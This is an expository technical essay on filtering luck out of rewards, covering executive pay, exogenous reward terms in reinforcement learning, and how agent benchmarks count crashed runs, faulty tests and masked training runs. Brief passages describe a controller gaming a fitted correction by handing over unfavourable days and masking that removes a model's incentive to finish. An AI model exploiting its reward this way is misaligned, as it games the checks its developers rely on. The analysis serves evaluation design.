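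Gopalan and colleagues tested the idea on American pay data from 1992 to 2006. Pay was more sensitive to sector performance in companies with several lines of business, especially when those lines did not rise and fall together. Chief executives can gain most by shifting resources in such companies. Pay was also more sensitive for chief executives than for their subordinates, who have less say over strategy. The model predicts some of the lopsidedness too, because its best contract rewards good sector performance more than it punishes bad. These findings fit the theory, but companies with several lines of business differ from others in many ways, so the pattern does not prove that boards meant to reward forecasting.

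Bertrand and Mullainathan anticipated arguments of this kind. They agreed that owners should reward a manager who foresees an oil shock better than others do. But their tests measured the pay rise at the average company, and a manager who responds just as others do has shown no special foresight.

The disagreement turns partly on what the owners subtract. Suppose a heating controller runs a heat pump and has a hot-water tank. It can store heat the day before a cold spell, while the air is milder and the pump more efficient. If the owner subtracts the energy that a standard controller would use in the same weather, the saving still shows up in the score. If the owner instead re-estimates expected use each month from the controller's own record, expected use on cold days falls too, and the reward for planning ahead disappears. A fixed standard takes out the luck and leaves in the response to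 it. For people it has a drawback, because a cautious manager may copy the standard to keep her pay steady. (When the standard is the performance of other managers, she may also be able to sabotage or collude with them.)

Filtering can also bring little benefit if it is applied to the wrong part of a contract. Many executives hold stock options, which let them buy shares at a set price, called the strike price. An indexed option has a strike price that rises with the market, so the executive does not profit from a general boom. Dittmann, Maug and Spalt (2014), in *Indexing Executive Compensation Contracts*, fitted a standard model of pay to each chief executive in a large American sample and calculated what indexing would cost if it had to preserve the executive's incentives and leave her no worse off. Indexing all options raised the cost of pay by more than 50% on average, and only about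 15% of companies gained. When each company could choose the best proportion to index, the average saving was 2.3%, and three-quarters of companies chose to index none.

Indexing an option makes its value less volatile, which helps, but it also takes away the market's expected growth and raises the price the shares must beat. The option is then less likely to pay anything, so it gives the executive less reason to work, and the company has to pay more to restore that incentive. Dittmann and colleagues stress that this does not contradict the informativeness principle. The principle implies that an optimal contract filters out external risk, but that contract is generally a complicated curve, and indexing a simple option does not necessarily bring it closer to that curve.

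Limits on pay create further exceptions, because most contracts cannot pay a manager less than zero. *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) shows that an informative signal may then have no value, since a contract that already pays nothing for a result cannot pay less when the signal is bad. Their later paper, *How Should Performance Signals Affect Contracts?* (2021), works out how a useful signal should change a manager's options. Signs that conditions were bad for everyone, such as a weak industry, should lower the result at which an option starts to pay. The number of options should depend only on how precisely the result measures effort. By analogy, a heating controller should be judged by a different standard on a cold day, and a day with a faulty meter should count for less.

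Later theory changes the principle for cases where the manager can fine-tune all the performance measures together, including how they vary with one another. The best contract then works as if the owners were using the measures to estimate the outcome they value, rather than to infer the manager's action. An extra measure helps only if it improves that estimate, so extra measures add nothing if the owners can write the outcome into the contract directly. This may help to explain why real contracts depend on only a handful of measures. The assumption of fine-tuning suits measures that a manager can shape, such as customer-satisfaction scores, but not external conditions such as the outdoor temperature.

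### What carries over to AI

The economic case for filtering luck out of pay rests on managers' dislike of risk. A manager whose pay varies with the oil price will want higher average pay to compensate, so owners save money by removing that variation. Holmström notes that the problem disappears if the manager is indifferent to risk, because the owners can give her the whole result, including luck, minus a fixed sum, and she will still make the best choices. An AI system trained to maximise expected return is in much the same position. It does not need a higher average reward to make up for variation, and it cannot leave for another employer.

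The statistical argument applies almost unchanged to AI systems. In Holmström's model, the best contract pays more for results that are more likely under high effort than under low effort, as though the owners were inferring what the manager did. He finds this surprising because the owners designed the contract and can already predict how she will respond to it. A training algorithm, however, does have to infer from noisy results which schedule is better, and so does an owner comparing two finished controllers. Luck makes those results noisier, so both need more days of data.

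The best weight on a signal therefore matters for an AI system, even though the original reason for choosing it does not apply. The weighted signal can serve as a baseline, so a badly chosen weight may slow learning but will not change the system's goal.

The argument for exposing managers to shocks also applies to AI systems, because it depends on what the agent can do about a shock, not on its attitude to risk. A heating controller with no storage and no forecast can do little to prepare for a cold spell. Once it has a storage tank and tomorrow's forecast, its designers need to judge it against a standard that does not adjust to its past performance, or they will train it to ignore the forecast.

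## When can part of the reward be removed because the system cannot affect it?

Subtracting the weather's effect from one day's energy use is simple, because the schedule a controller picks in the morning cannot change that day's weather. It is harder over many days, because heat stored on Monday affects the energy the building needs on Tuesday, and a condition that no single action changes may still respond to a long series of actions. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen) shows when a designer can remove a term from the reward at every step without changing which policy is best.

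### Splitting the state and the reward

Their setting is the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each step the system observes a *state*, which holds everything about the present that helps to predict the future, and takes an action a. A new state follows, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. Suppose the state has two parts, s = (e, x). For the heating controller, x might hold the outdoor temperature and the forecast, and e the temperatures of the rooms and the hot-water tank. The part x is external if the probabilities of the next state factor as

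P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | e, x, a).

The first factor contains neither a nor e. It must exclude e as well as a because actions change e, which can then affect anything that depends on it. Office attendance fails this test because it depends on e, even though today's thermostat setting has no effect on how many people came in this morning. The second factor does contain x, since the weather can affect the building but not the reverse.

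The reward must also be a sum of two terms,

r = r_exo(x) + r_end(e, x, a),

where "exo" stands for exogenous and "end" for endogenous, meaning the part that the system's actions can affect. On a day when the cold adds 60 kWh and the better schedule would otherwise use 290, the reward of −350 splits into −60 and −290.

This requirement is weak because r_end may also depend on the weather. If a schedule saves 20 kWh on cold days and 10 on mild ones, the savings stay in r_end. Any reward fits the formula if r_exo is zero, so in practice the designer has to ask how much of the reward can go into r_exo. The split is also not unique, since moving 20 kWh from one term to the other on every cold day gives another split that satisfies the same conditions.

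### Why the best policy stays the same

Write V(e, x; h) for the highest expected return the system can get with h steps left, γ for the discount applied to each later step, and m_exo and m_end for the averages of the two reward terms. Dietterich and colleagues prove that V is the sum of two values:

V(e, x; h) = V_exo(x; h) + V_end(e, x; h)

V_exo(x; h) = m_exo(x) + γ · E[V_exo(x′; h − 1)]

V_end(e, x; h) = maxₐ { m_end(e, x, a) + γ · E[V_end(e′, x′; h − 1)] }

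The equation for V_exo adds up only what the weather is expected to contribute over the rest of the run, and it contains no choice of action.

The proof works backwards from the last step. With one step left, the best return is the maximum over actions of m_exo(x) + m_end(e, x, a). The first term is the same for every action, so it comes outside the maximum, and the split holds. Now suppose the split holds with h − 1 steps left. With h steps left, the best return is

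maxₐ { m_exo(x) + m_end(e, x, a) + γ · E[V_exo(x′; h − 1)] + γ · E[V_end(e′, x′; h − 1)] }.

The third term is an average over x′, whose distribution depends only on x. It is therefore the same for every action and comes outside the maximum together with m_exo(x). Those two terms add up to V_exo(x; h), and the maximum of the remaining terms is V_end(e, x; h). Since no policy can change V_exo, a policy that is optimal for the controllable reward is also optimal for the full reward.

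The same argument applies to the many far from optimal policies that training passes through, if we replace the maximum with the action that a given policy would take. Removing r_exo then changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies and the differences between their returns stay the same.

### Bad fits and wrong classifications

The proof does not require r_exo to be the weather's true effect. A designer could subtract any function f(x) at every step, even a badly fitted one, because no policy changes the distribution of x at any step. The expected total of f over the run is therefore the same under every policy.

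In an extreme case, an engineer might get the sign wrong and add the weather's effect a second time instead of subtracting it. The standard deviation due to weather would double to 120 kWh and the total variance would rise to 14,500. The owner would then need 1,160 days under each policy to detect the 10 kWh saving, compared with 296 without any correction. The better schedule would still come out 10 kWh ahead on average, so the mistake lengthens the test but does not change its expected result.

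Treating a controllable variable as external is much worse. Suppose the controller with a heat pump and a hot-water tank uses 20 kWh to warm the tank on a mild evening, which saves 30 kWh on the cold day that follows, for a net saving of 10 kWh. A designer notices that days with a warm tank at dawn use less energy. The dawn temperature is set before the day's first decision, so the designer classes it as a starting condition and subtracts its effect. This correction cancels the 30 kWh saving but leaves the 20 kWh used on the previous evening's record. Warming the tank now appears to waste 20 kWh, so training will teach the controller to leave it cold, and more data would only reinforce this.

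When it is unclear whether the system can affect a variable, that variable's effect should stay in the reward, because removing something the system can control can change which policy is best. Keeping a variable that turns out to be external is a less serious mistake, since it adds noise.

The proof that a badly fitted correction is safe also assumes that the number of steps is fixed in advance. Suppose the correction credits the controller with 20 kWh too much on cold days and 20 kWh too little on mild ones. If every policy runs for the same winter, these errors are the same for all of them. But if the controller can hand over to manual operation, and the days it hands over score zero, it can gain by keeping the cold days and handing over the mild ones.

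### Removing a reward term and hiding a variable

A condition removed from the reward may still be needed as an input to the controller, as the cooling load is in the chiller plants. In the equations, V_end depends on x as well as e, even when r_exo contains everything that can be removed.

Suppose half the days are mild and half are cold, and the controller can start the heating early or late. An early start wastes some heat on a mild day. A late start on a cold day forces the heat pump to use its electric backup heater. If comfort is the same in every case, the building's energy use is as follows.

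| | Late start | Early start | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild day | 230 kWh | 250 kWh | 240 kWh |
| Cold day | 370 kWh | 350 kWh | 360 kWh |

A controller with weather data starts late on mild days and early on cold ones, and averages 290 kWh a day. Subtracting 240 kWh on mild days and 360 kWh on cold days leaves the late start at −10 on mild days and +10 on cold days, and the early start at +10 and −10, so the best choices don't change. But a controller without weather data has to use one start time throughout, and averages 300 kWh with either. Hiding the weather from the controller therefore adds 10 kWh a day, as much as the better schedule saved in the original example.

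The learning systems in Dietterich and colleagues' experiments all observed the full state. Only the reward differed between them.

Hiding the variable is sometimes harmless. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) uses a stricter split, in which the next controllable state depends only on the current controllable state and the action. If the controllable reward also ignores x, then x is irrelevant to which action is best. A television playing in the background of a robot's camera image would be an example, but outdoor temperature would not, because it changes how fast the rooms cool.

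### When removal slows learning

Removing a term that the system cannot affect usually reduces the noise in its reward, though not always. Write B_x for the total external reward over one run under a fixed policy and B_e for the total controllable reward. The variance of the full return is

Var[B_x + B_e] = Var[B_x] + Var[B_e] + 2 · Cov[B_x, B_e],

where the covariance is positive if the two totals tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. After removal only Var[B_e] remains. That is an improvement exactly when

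Var[B_x] > −2 · Cov[B_x, B_e].

Dietterich and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how likely an average is to be far from its expected value, to relate the variance of the return to the number of runs needed. Var/(δε²) runs, where Var is that variance, are enough to estimate a policy's expected return to within ε with a probability of error of at most δ. This bound is conservative, but it is proportional to the variance, so lowering the variance lowers the bound by the same factor. The result applies only to evaluating one fixed policy. Dietterich and colleagues expect similar gains in learning but have not proved them.

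Removing the external part of the reward lowers the variance when σ_x > −2ρσ_e, where σ_x and σ_e are the standard deviations of the external and controllable totals and ρ is their correlation. Since ρ cannot fall below −1, removal always helps if the external part's standard deviation is more than twice the controllable part's. For example, a schedule that saves 20 kWh on cold days and nothing on mild ones slightly offsets the effect of the weather. But if the weather adds or removes 60 kWh, removing its effect cuts the variance from 2,600 to 200.

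The condition fails when the system's own actions cancel most of the external variation. Suppose a large heat store lets the building draw about 300 kWh from the grid every day, whatever the weather, with a standard deviation of 10 kWh. Subtracting the usual effect of the weather would add back variation with a standard deviation of 60 kWh, so comparing two policies would take 296 days instead of 8.

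Dietterich and colleagues built a small test case that fails in the same way. An external quantity X keeps 90% of its value at each step and receives a random shock. A controllable quantity E also persists, but the action changes it, and a higher X raises it slightly. The external reward is highest when X is −3, and the controllable reward is highest when E is 3. A rise in X therefore tends to lower the external reward and raise the controllable one. The variance of the external return was 0.235, less than the 0.388 that the condition required, so removing the external reward increased the variance of the return by 0.153. As predicted, a learner trained on the true controllable reward improved more slowly than one trained on the full reward.

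The paper also gives recursive formulas for the variance and covariance, so that a designer can check the condition in every state before removing anything. But the formulas use the transition probabilities and average rewards, which a designer often doesn't know. The designer can skip this check if the external reward averages zero in every state, because it is then pure noise and removing it always helps.

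### Finding the external variables from data

A thermostat obviously cannot affect the outdoor temperature, but external quantities are harder to identify when each measurement mixes them with controllable ones. In the test case, the learner saw only two mixtures of an external quantity X and a controllable quantity E, 0.4X + 0.6E and 0.7X + 0.3E. These are like readings from two sensors near a window, each affected by both the outdoor temperature (X) and the indoor temperature (E). Actions change both readings, so neither is external, but twice the second reading minus the first is exactly X, which actions cannot affect.

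Dietterich and colleagues' procedure looks for such combinations. The learner first trains on the full reward for a while and records each state, action, reward and next state. An algorithm then searches for weighted sums of the state variables. Once the current values of these sums are known, their next values should be unrelated to the action and the rest of the state. Ideally, the conditional mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another when a third is known, would be zero. This is hard to optimise, so the procedure uses a measure based on partial correlation and, in the main experiments, accepts values below 0.05.

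The paper gives two algorithms for finding the external part of the state. The global algorithm starts by assuming that the whole state is external, finds the best set of combinations of that size, and tries smaller sets until one passes. The stepwise algorithm is faster and adds one combination at a time. It cannot fully test a candidate at first, because the rest of the state is unknown until the external part is complete. It therefore looks for a combination that the action does not predict, and keeps it only if it also passes a test against the remaining state. The second test matters for variables such as office attendance, which today's action does not affect but room temperature may.

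Finally, a linear regression predicts the reward from the external variables, and the learner trains on the residual, the actual reward minus the prediction. The regression runs once, on the early data, and the correction then stays fixed.

In the test case where removal should have slowed learning, learners that used the discovered split kept pace with the one trained on the full reward. Dietterich and colleagues attribute this to additional external structure they had not noticed. The regression may also be part of the explanation, because it predicts the *total* reward from X and so includes any part of the controllable reward that varies with X. It therefore estimates the variance-minimising weight from the theory of managers' pay instead of the true external effect. With the large heat store, for instance, energy use hardly varies with the weather, so a regression would subtract almost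 nothing. This cannot be a complete account, because least squares only guarantees that single-step rewards in the fitted data vary no more than before, whereas the covariance condition concerns whole runs. But it suggests that a fitted correction can be safer than one from a physical model of the weather's effect, so long as the variables are truly external.

Deciding which variables are external is the weak point. Partial correlation detects linear relationships, so it can miss an action that makes a variable more erratic without changing its average. The early data must also include enough different actions. If a controller hardly ever changes a setting, as in the records Luo and colleagues inherited, almost nothing will appear to depend on that setting, and controllable variables will be mistaken for external ones. Dietterich and colleagues describe how best to explore for this purpose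 as an important open question.

The tolerance is also a problem because a small effect can build up over many steps. If chilly rooms reduce attendance by 0.2% a day, the drop will be too small to notice among ordinary daily fluctuations, but after 150 days attendance will have fallen by about 26%. A statistical test on single steps therefore can't replace thinking about how a variable might respond over the whole period.

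### The mobile-network experiment

The problem that prompted this work was managing a mobile-phone network. The system sets a signal-power threshold that determines when a phone may switch to a frequency band with a stronger signal. Its reward is minus the percentage of users with low bandwidth. That percentage depends heavily on how many people are using the network, which varies with news, special events and traffic accidents.

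Dietterich and colleagues built a simulator from five days of hourly data from a 105-cell network. The simulator joined segments of the recorded histories into new ones. The state had five features, including the number of active users, the quality of the radio channel and the share of small data packets. The learners used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. The researchers tested the learned policies from ten starting states and measured their improvement over the manufacturer's recommended configuration. They repeated the experiment 20 times.

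Learners that used either discovery algorithm converged in 165 steps. By then, the learner trained on the full reward had improved 73% as much, and it needed about 90 more steps to catch up. The correction therefore saved about a third of the training steps and led to the same final performance, as the theory predicts.

This gain is useful but far smaller than the 37-fold reduction in the heating example. One likely reason is that the full-reward learner also observed the number of active users, so it could learn that busy hours bring more low bandwidth under any setting. That already gave it part of the benefit of the subtraction. A learner that could not predict the external part of its reward would probably have gained more from the subtraction.

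The test took place in the simulator, which was built from five days of data from 105 cells (at most 12,600 hourly records), not on the live network. The number of active users also may not be fully external. People with a slow connection may give up, so a poor setting could reduce the load that the correction treats as outside the system's control.

The other experiments used artificial problems. In one, a car learned the quickest route to an office through a small road network. A road that took 3 units of time earned a reward of 1/3, but every reward also included a traffic term with a long-run standard deviation of about 2.3. Both discovery methods learned much faster than the full-reward learner and matched a learner that had the true split. This problem was unusually easy to split because the same traffic term applied to every road. A real traffic jam slows some routes more than others,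 so a designer could subtract only the general level of traffic, leaving the differences between roads in the reward.

A larger artificial problem had 15 external and 15 controllable variables. For the first 1,000 steps, all the learners trained on the full reward, and their controllable reward fell. After the reward was split, the learners trained on the controllable reward alone did substantially better than the one that continued with the full reward, although Q-learning would have needed to run much longer to find the best policy.

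### Partially controllable decision processes

Dietterich (2026) presented the main theorem unchanged in a talk at Cambridge, *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards*. It still requires the reward to be a sum of two terms. Researchers have recently studied what else a learner can gain from knowing which variables are external.

Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, use the same split of the state but do not change the reward. They assume that the system already knows how its actions affect the controllable part. For example, a trader knows how a sale changes the number of shares she holds, and only has to learn how prices move. If she trades too little to affect the market, she can use each day's prices to work out how every possible strategy would have done that day.

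The size of this advantage appears in bounds on *regret*, the total return a learner loses, compared with the best policy, while it learns. Let |X| and |E| be the numbers of external and controllable states, |A| the number of actions, H the number of steps in a run and K the number of runs. If we leave out logarithms and smaller terms, the bound for a standard algorithm that learns a model of its environment is proportional to

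H² · √(|X| · |E| · |A| · K),

and for Maran and colleagues' version it is proportional to

H² · √(|X| · K).

The trading experiment had 101 possible holdings and 101 actions, so dropping |E| and |A| from such a bound divides it by √(101 × 101), or 101. These bounds are worst-case guarantees, and the actual difference in learning speed can be larger or smaller.

The improved algorithm also needs no exploration bonus, the extra credit that standard methods give to actions they have rarely tried. A heating controller that had settled on the old schedule could calculate how much energy the better one would have used in the observed weather, without trying it, if it had a model of how each schedule affects the building. A second algorithm applies the same idea to Q-learning. After each price movement, it updates the estimated value of all 10,201 combinations of holding and action, whereas ordinary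 Q-learning updates only the one that occurred.

Maran and colleagues tested the first algorithm on a simulated taxi that had to collect and deliver passengers on a 5 × 5 grid, with random traffic at three points. It found the best policy within a few episodes, compared with thousands for the standard algorithm. Part of that gap arose because the standard algorithm, unlike the first, had to learn how the taxi moves. In the trading task, the modified Q-learning converged within roughly 10 to 100 episodes, while ordinary Q-learning improved slowly. Proximal policy optimisation, a widely used method based on neural networks, could reach a similar return but was unstable during training.

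The theory covers only problems small enough to list every state in a table, and it assumes that the system observes every external variable. It also requires the controllable part to be known, which is a strong assumption for a building, whose rooms and equipment never behave exactly as designed. Maran and colleagues suggest learning that part from data as well, which would lose some of the advantage.

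They also prove that, because of external conditions that subtraction cannot remove, for any algorithm there is some problem on which its regret is at least of the order √(|X| · K). Even a system that knows its own effects perfectly may have to learn how the external variables behave, because its best action can depend on their future values. For example, a heating controller with a storage tank has to learn how often a mild evening precedes a cold morning, whether or not its reward includes the weather.

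Which variables count as external can depend on small physical details. In Maran and colleagues' example of a reservoir, the operator decides how much water to release, and the model treats the net inflow from rain, rivers and evaporation as external. But evaporation depends on the water's surface area, which in most reservoirs changes with the water level and so with earlier releases. The assumption holds well enough if the reservoir's walls are nearly vertical and evaporation is small compared with the inflow from rivers.

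One formal result seems to make the classification trivial. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* shows that any decision process with discrete states and actions can be rewritten so that the external part evolves randomly by itself and the controllable part follows from it by known, deterministic rules. One can imagine drawing, before each step, a random outcome for every combination of state and action. The system's action does not affect this list of outcomes, only which entry takes effect.

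Such a list is external in the formal sense, but it is little help in correcting a reward. With 10 states and 2 actions there are 10²⁰ possible lists, so a regret bound that grows with the number of external states is too large to be useful. A designer also could not subtract the list's effect, because the designer only ever observes one of its entries. Outdoor temperature, by contrast, is useful because a thermometer can measure it whichever schedule the controller follows.

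## Should a run count when it fails for reasons outside the system?

An engineer can correct an energy figure for cold weather, but when a server crashes halfway through a programming task, there is often no result to correct. The evaluator then has to decide how to count the missing result.

Suppose a developer gives 100 tasks to a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs over many steps. It passes 50 and fails 44, and the other 6 runs crash because of a fault in the test server. Five of those six would have failed anyway and one would have passed, so a test without crashes would have given 51%. Counting the crashes as failures gives 50%. Dropping them gives 50 out of 94, or 53.2%. Rerunning the six on a working server gives 51%, if the reruns turn out as the originals would have. Fixing the server and repeating the whole test also gives 51% on average, but takes 100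 new runs instead of 6.

Dropping crashed runs does worst here because it assumes they would have passed as often as the others. Let k be the share of runs that crashed, s the pass rate of the finished runs and q the pass rate the crashed runs would have had. The true score is (1 − k)s + kq, so dropping crashed runs overstates it by k(s − q), while counting them as failures understates it by kq. Dropping them is more accurate only if q is more than half of s. In the example, q is 17% and s is 53%. If crashes were random, as in a power cut, q would equal s, but hard tasks often need long runs and a lot of memory, which makes them more likely to crash.

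Rerunning works if the crash was unrelated to what the agent did. If the agent's own program ran out of memory, a rerun under the same limit may well crash too, and repeating it until one attempt finishes counts only the attempts that happened to use less memory. The developer also has to decide whether to repeat a run based on whether it crashed, not on its score, because results vary between runs and a second try at every failure would raise any agent's score. If reruns are impossible, the developer can report a range, here from 50% if all six crashed runs would have failed to 56% if all six would have passed.

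### Memory limits in Terminal-Bench

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents. Each task comes with a recommended amount of processing power and memory. Anthropic's servers at first guaranteed each task this amount and allowed no more, so a brief spike in memory use could kill a run. The official leaderboard used a system that allowed such spikes, and Anthropic's scores did not match the leaderboard's.

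Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit. Crashes fell from 5.8% of runs under the strict limit to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. Scores rose by 6 percentage points between the strict limit and no limit (p < 0.01), but most of the rise came after resources passed three times the recommended level. The change up to that level was within the noise (p = 0.40), and Anthropic found that most of the crashed runs were not on the way to a correct solution.

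When the limit of three times the recommended resources was removed, crashes fell by 1.6 points and scores rose by almost 4. Fewer crashes can explain at most 1.6 points of that rise, even if every run saved from a crash passed. The rest must have come from tasks becoming easier, because the agent could now install large packages or run tests that need a lot of memory.

One of the tasks involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some AI models start by installing the usual data-science packages, which exceeds a tight memory limit before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. The memory limit is an external condition, but whether a run reaches it depends on the AI model. Anthropic considers it legitimate to test agents under tight or generous limits, as long as the limit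 is reported with the score.

Anthropic advises guaranteeing each task a certain amount of memory and setting a separate, higher limit at which the server kills the run. The limit should be low enough that scores at the two levels are within noise of each other. A limit of three times the recommended amount met this standard and removed about two-thirds of the crashes. But a small test is so noisy that almost any limit will meet the standard, and p = 0.40 does not establish that the extra memory had no effect. The reported figures imply that scores rose by about 2 points between the recommended amount and three times that amount, and the top models on a leaderboard are often only a few points apart. Anthropic also recommends scepticism about gaps of less than 3 points unless the set-ups match.

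The right multiple also depends on the benchmark. Anthropic repeated the test with ten attempts at each of 227 problems from SWE-bench, where agents fix real bugs in open-source software. Five times the usual memory raised scores by only 1.54 points, as expected for tasks that need less memory.

Terminal-Bench adopted the method for version 4.0 in August 2026. Its maintainers ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose settings that did not affect the final scores. They gave every task a time limit of eight hours, fixed 19 tasks and removed 8. The most capable models now rarely or never run out of time. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 sometimes did, but it used 21.6 billion tokens (the units of text a model processes) on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. With a limit this long, a timeout is probably caused by the model and should count as a failure.

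Developers can also tell from the new version numbers which old results remain usable. They have to run every model again after a change to the tasks or their resources. After a change to the grader, they only have to regrade the old runs, and a change to the documentation requires neither.

### Tests that reject correct answers

A run can finish normally and still receive the wrong grade. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that software engineers screened in 2024 for clear descriptions and fair tests. The agent sees the bug report and the code but not the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently across 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

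In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a solution that uses any other name fails before the tests check what it does. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One of these problems describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three.

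The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. It covered only problems that a model often failed, so the rate of faulty problems among the other 362 is unknown and probably lower. If no model could solve any of the 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

Faulty tests can favour models that saw the projects in training, so removing the faulty problems may change the models' ranking. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly request, and the model's written reasoning refers to the software version that introduced it.

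After recommending that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. In the audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249 (34.1%). In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an individual's audit of the full set put the unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

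The lower figure is compatible with OpenAI's because some broken tasks are too easy. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the fault the engineers chose most often was that the tests let incomplete solutions pass. The best model also passes 80.3% of the tasks, more than the 70% that would be possible if all the broken tasks were unsolvable.

Developers who look for faulty tests only among failed runs will miss tests that accept wrong answers. Correcting only the undeserved failures then biases the score upwards. A fairer audit also inspects passing runs and removes the same tasks from every model's score.

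### Masking unfinished runs in training

During training, an undeserved zero pushes the model away from whatever it did before the crash. Many developers prevent this by *masking* the run, or leaving it out of the update. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) score a run as zero if the agent's own program loops forever or exhausts its memory. They mask a run if the server detects that it caused the fault, for example when another run on the same machine used up the memory. They do this before averaging the rewards for the group of attempts at a task, so the remaining attempts form a smaller group. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a more cautious rule, which leaves out the whole group, without replacing it, if the reward for any attempt is unknown. Pu and colleagues retrained their model six times with one component changed each time, but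 they never varied the masking rule, so its separate effect is unknown.

Masking becomes dangerous when the agent's behaviour determines whether a run finishes. Let c be the probability that a run finishes and p the probability that a finished run passes. If unfinished runs count as failures, training raises the overall pass rate, c · p, whose gradient is

∇(c · p) = c∇p + p∇c.

The second term rewards the model for finishing more often. If the developer removes unfinished runs before computing the group's average, the average of the remaining rewards is close to p in a large group. Subtracting it from each finished run's reward gives an expected update of

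∇(c · p) − p∇c = c∇p,

leaving aside any division by the standard deviation. The model now has no incentive to finish.

Suppose an agent can take a light approach that finishes 90% of the time and passes in 50% of its finished runs, or a heavy one that finishes 40% of the time and passes in 60% of its finished runs. The light approach solves 45% of tasks and the heavy one 24%. Training that masks unfinished runs still favours the heavy approach, because only the pass rate among finished runs counts. An evaluator who drops unfinished runs from a leaderboard makes the same mistake.

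A milder form of masking counts unfinished runs as zero in the average but leaves them out of the update. The average is then c · p, and the expected update is c∇p + (1 − c)p∇c. If 20% of runs don't finish, the update keeps only a fifth of the original incentive to finish.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares both forms of masking with no masking, for answers cut off by a length limit. Masking improved accuracy on answers that finished within a short limit, as the formula predicts, but accuracy did not improve when the limit was long enough to avoid cutting answers off. The final training recipe used no mask. *EasyPPO* (2026) reports one run per method on mathematics problems. The usual form of filtering led to more cut-off answers and falling scores. Filtering the updates to the model, but not those to the separate network that predicts its rewards, did well at first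 but later collapsed.

Results for coding agents are mixed. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) masked every run that reached its limit on length, steps or time, and reported that this prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. Its explanation is that an agent may fix a bug without realising it and then edit other files at random. Rewarding such a run would reinforce the random edits, so masking it leaves credit only for solutions the agent deliberately submits.

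*SWE-Master* (2026) reports the opposite result. About 20% of runs early in training reached a limit, often because the model kept writing and rewriting tests instead of submitting. Training eventually collapsed when these runs scored zero, and it also collapsed when the researchers masked them, as DeepSWE had. Because 24.3% of the cut-off runs had already fixed the bug, the researchers instead graded the code as it stood when the run stopped and gave half the usual reward if it was correct. Training then remained stable. They attribute the disagreement with DeepSWE to differences in the starting model and the training tasks, but it is unclear which mattered more. The half reward has a clear advantage over either extreme because it credits a correct fix and still leaves the model better off if it submits.

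### Finding the cause of a crash

The timing of a failure is often the best evidence of its cause. SWE-Master masks runs whose container, the isolated environment the agent works in, fails to start, because the agent cannot have caused a failure that happened before it acted. *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark for robots, similarly excludes simulated runs in which the objects do not stay still for two seconds at the start. But it also excludes runs in which the simulated physics breaks down later, and a robot that handles objects roughly might cause more of these breakdowns. *PyVision-RL* (2026) even excludes runs in which the agent's own code failed or produced too many images. There was good reason to stop these runs, since they could have crashed the training program, but *PyVision-RL* could still have scored them as failures.

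Developers can also compare crash rates between models. If one model crashes on 8% of tasks and another on 2% on the same machines, the models must account for part of the difference. Repeatedly running a known correct solution would show roughly how often the servers fail on their own.

Even a purely external fault can affect some strategies more than others. Suppose a server has a 5% chance of crashing in each hour, and an agent can either spend one hour on a task and pass 50% of the time, or spend four hours and pass 55% of the time. If crashes count as failures, the scores are 47.5% and 44.8%, so training would reward the faster approach even though the slower one would do better on a reliable server. Excluding the crashed runs gives the right ranking here. Excluding failed runs gave the wrong ranking for the agent with the heavy approach, because that approach would also fail to finish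 in ordinary use under the same limits, whereas these crashes are caused by the test server.

Repairing the servers avoids having to choose whether to count failed runs. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit that found at least one failure of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent's code runs, in about 16% of runs. The team had first blamed its learning algorithm for slow progress and frequent crashes in training. Nearly full disks caused timeouts that spoiled 6–7% of runs, and incorrect settings reversed the grades on 6–7% of samples. The team reduced both problems to below 1% and the overall error rate to below 2%, and training collapses became about a tenth as frequent. This before-and-after comparison was made while the team was developing a new model, so other changes may have contributed, but no masking rule has comparable evidence.

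### At-fault collisions in driving tests

Tests of self-driving software raise the same question when another car hits the vehicle under test. nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, penalises a collision only if the vehicle could be responsible. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) lists three such cases: hitting something stationary, hitting a road user ahead, and hitting one in the next lane while changing lanes. nuPlan does not penalise the vehicle for being hit from behind or while stopped. An at-fault collision with a person or another vehicle reduces the scenario's score to 0, and one with a single object, such as a traffic cone, halves it.

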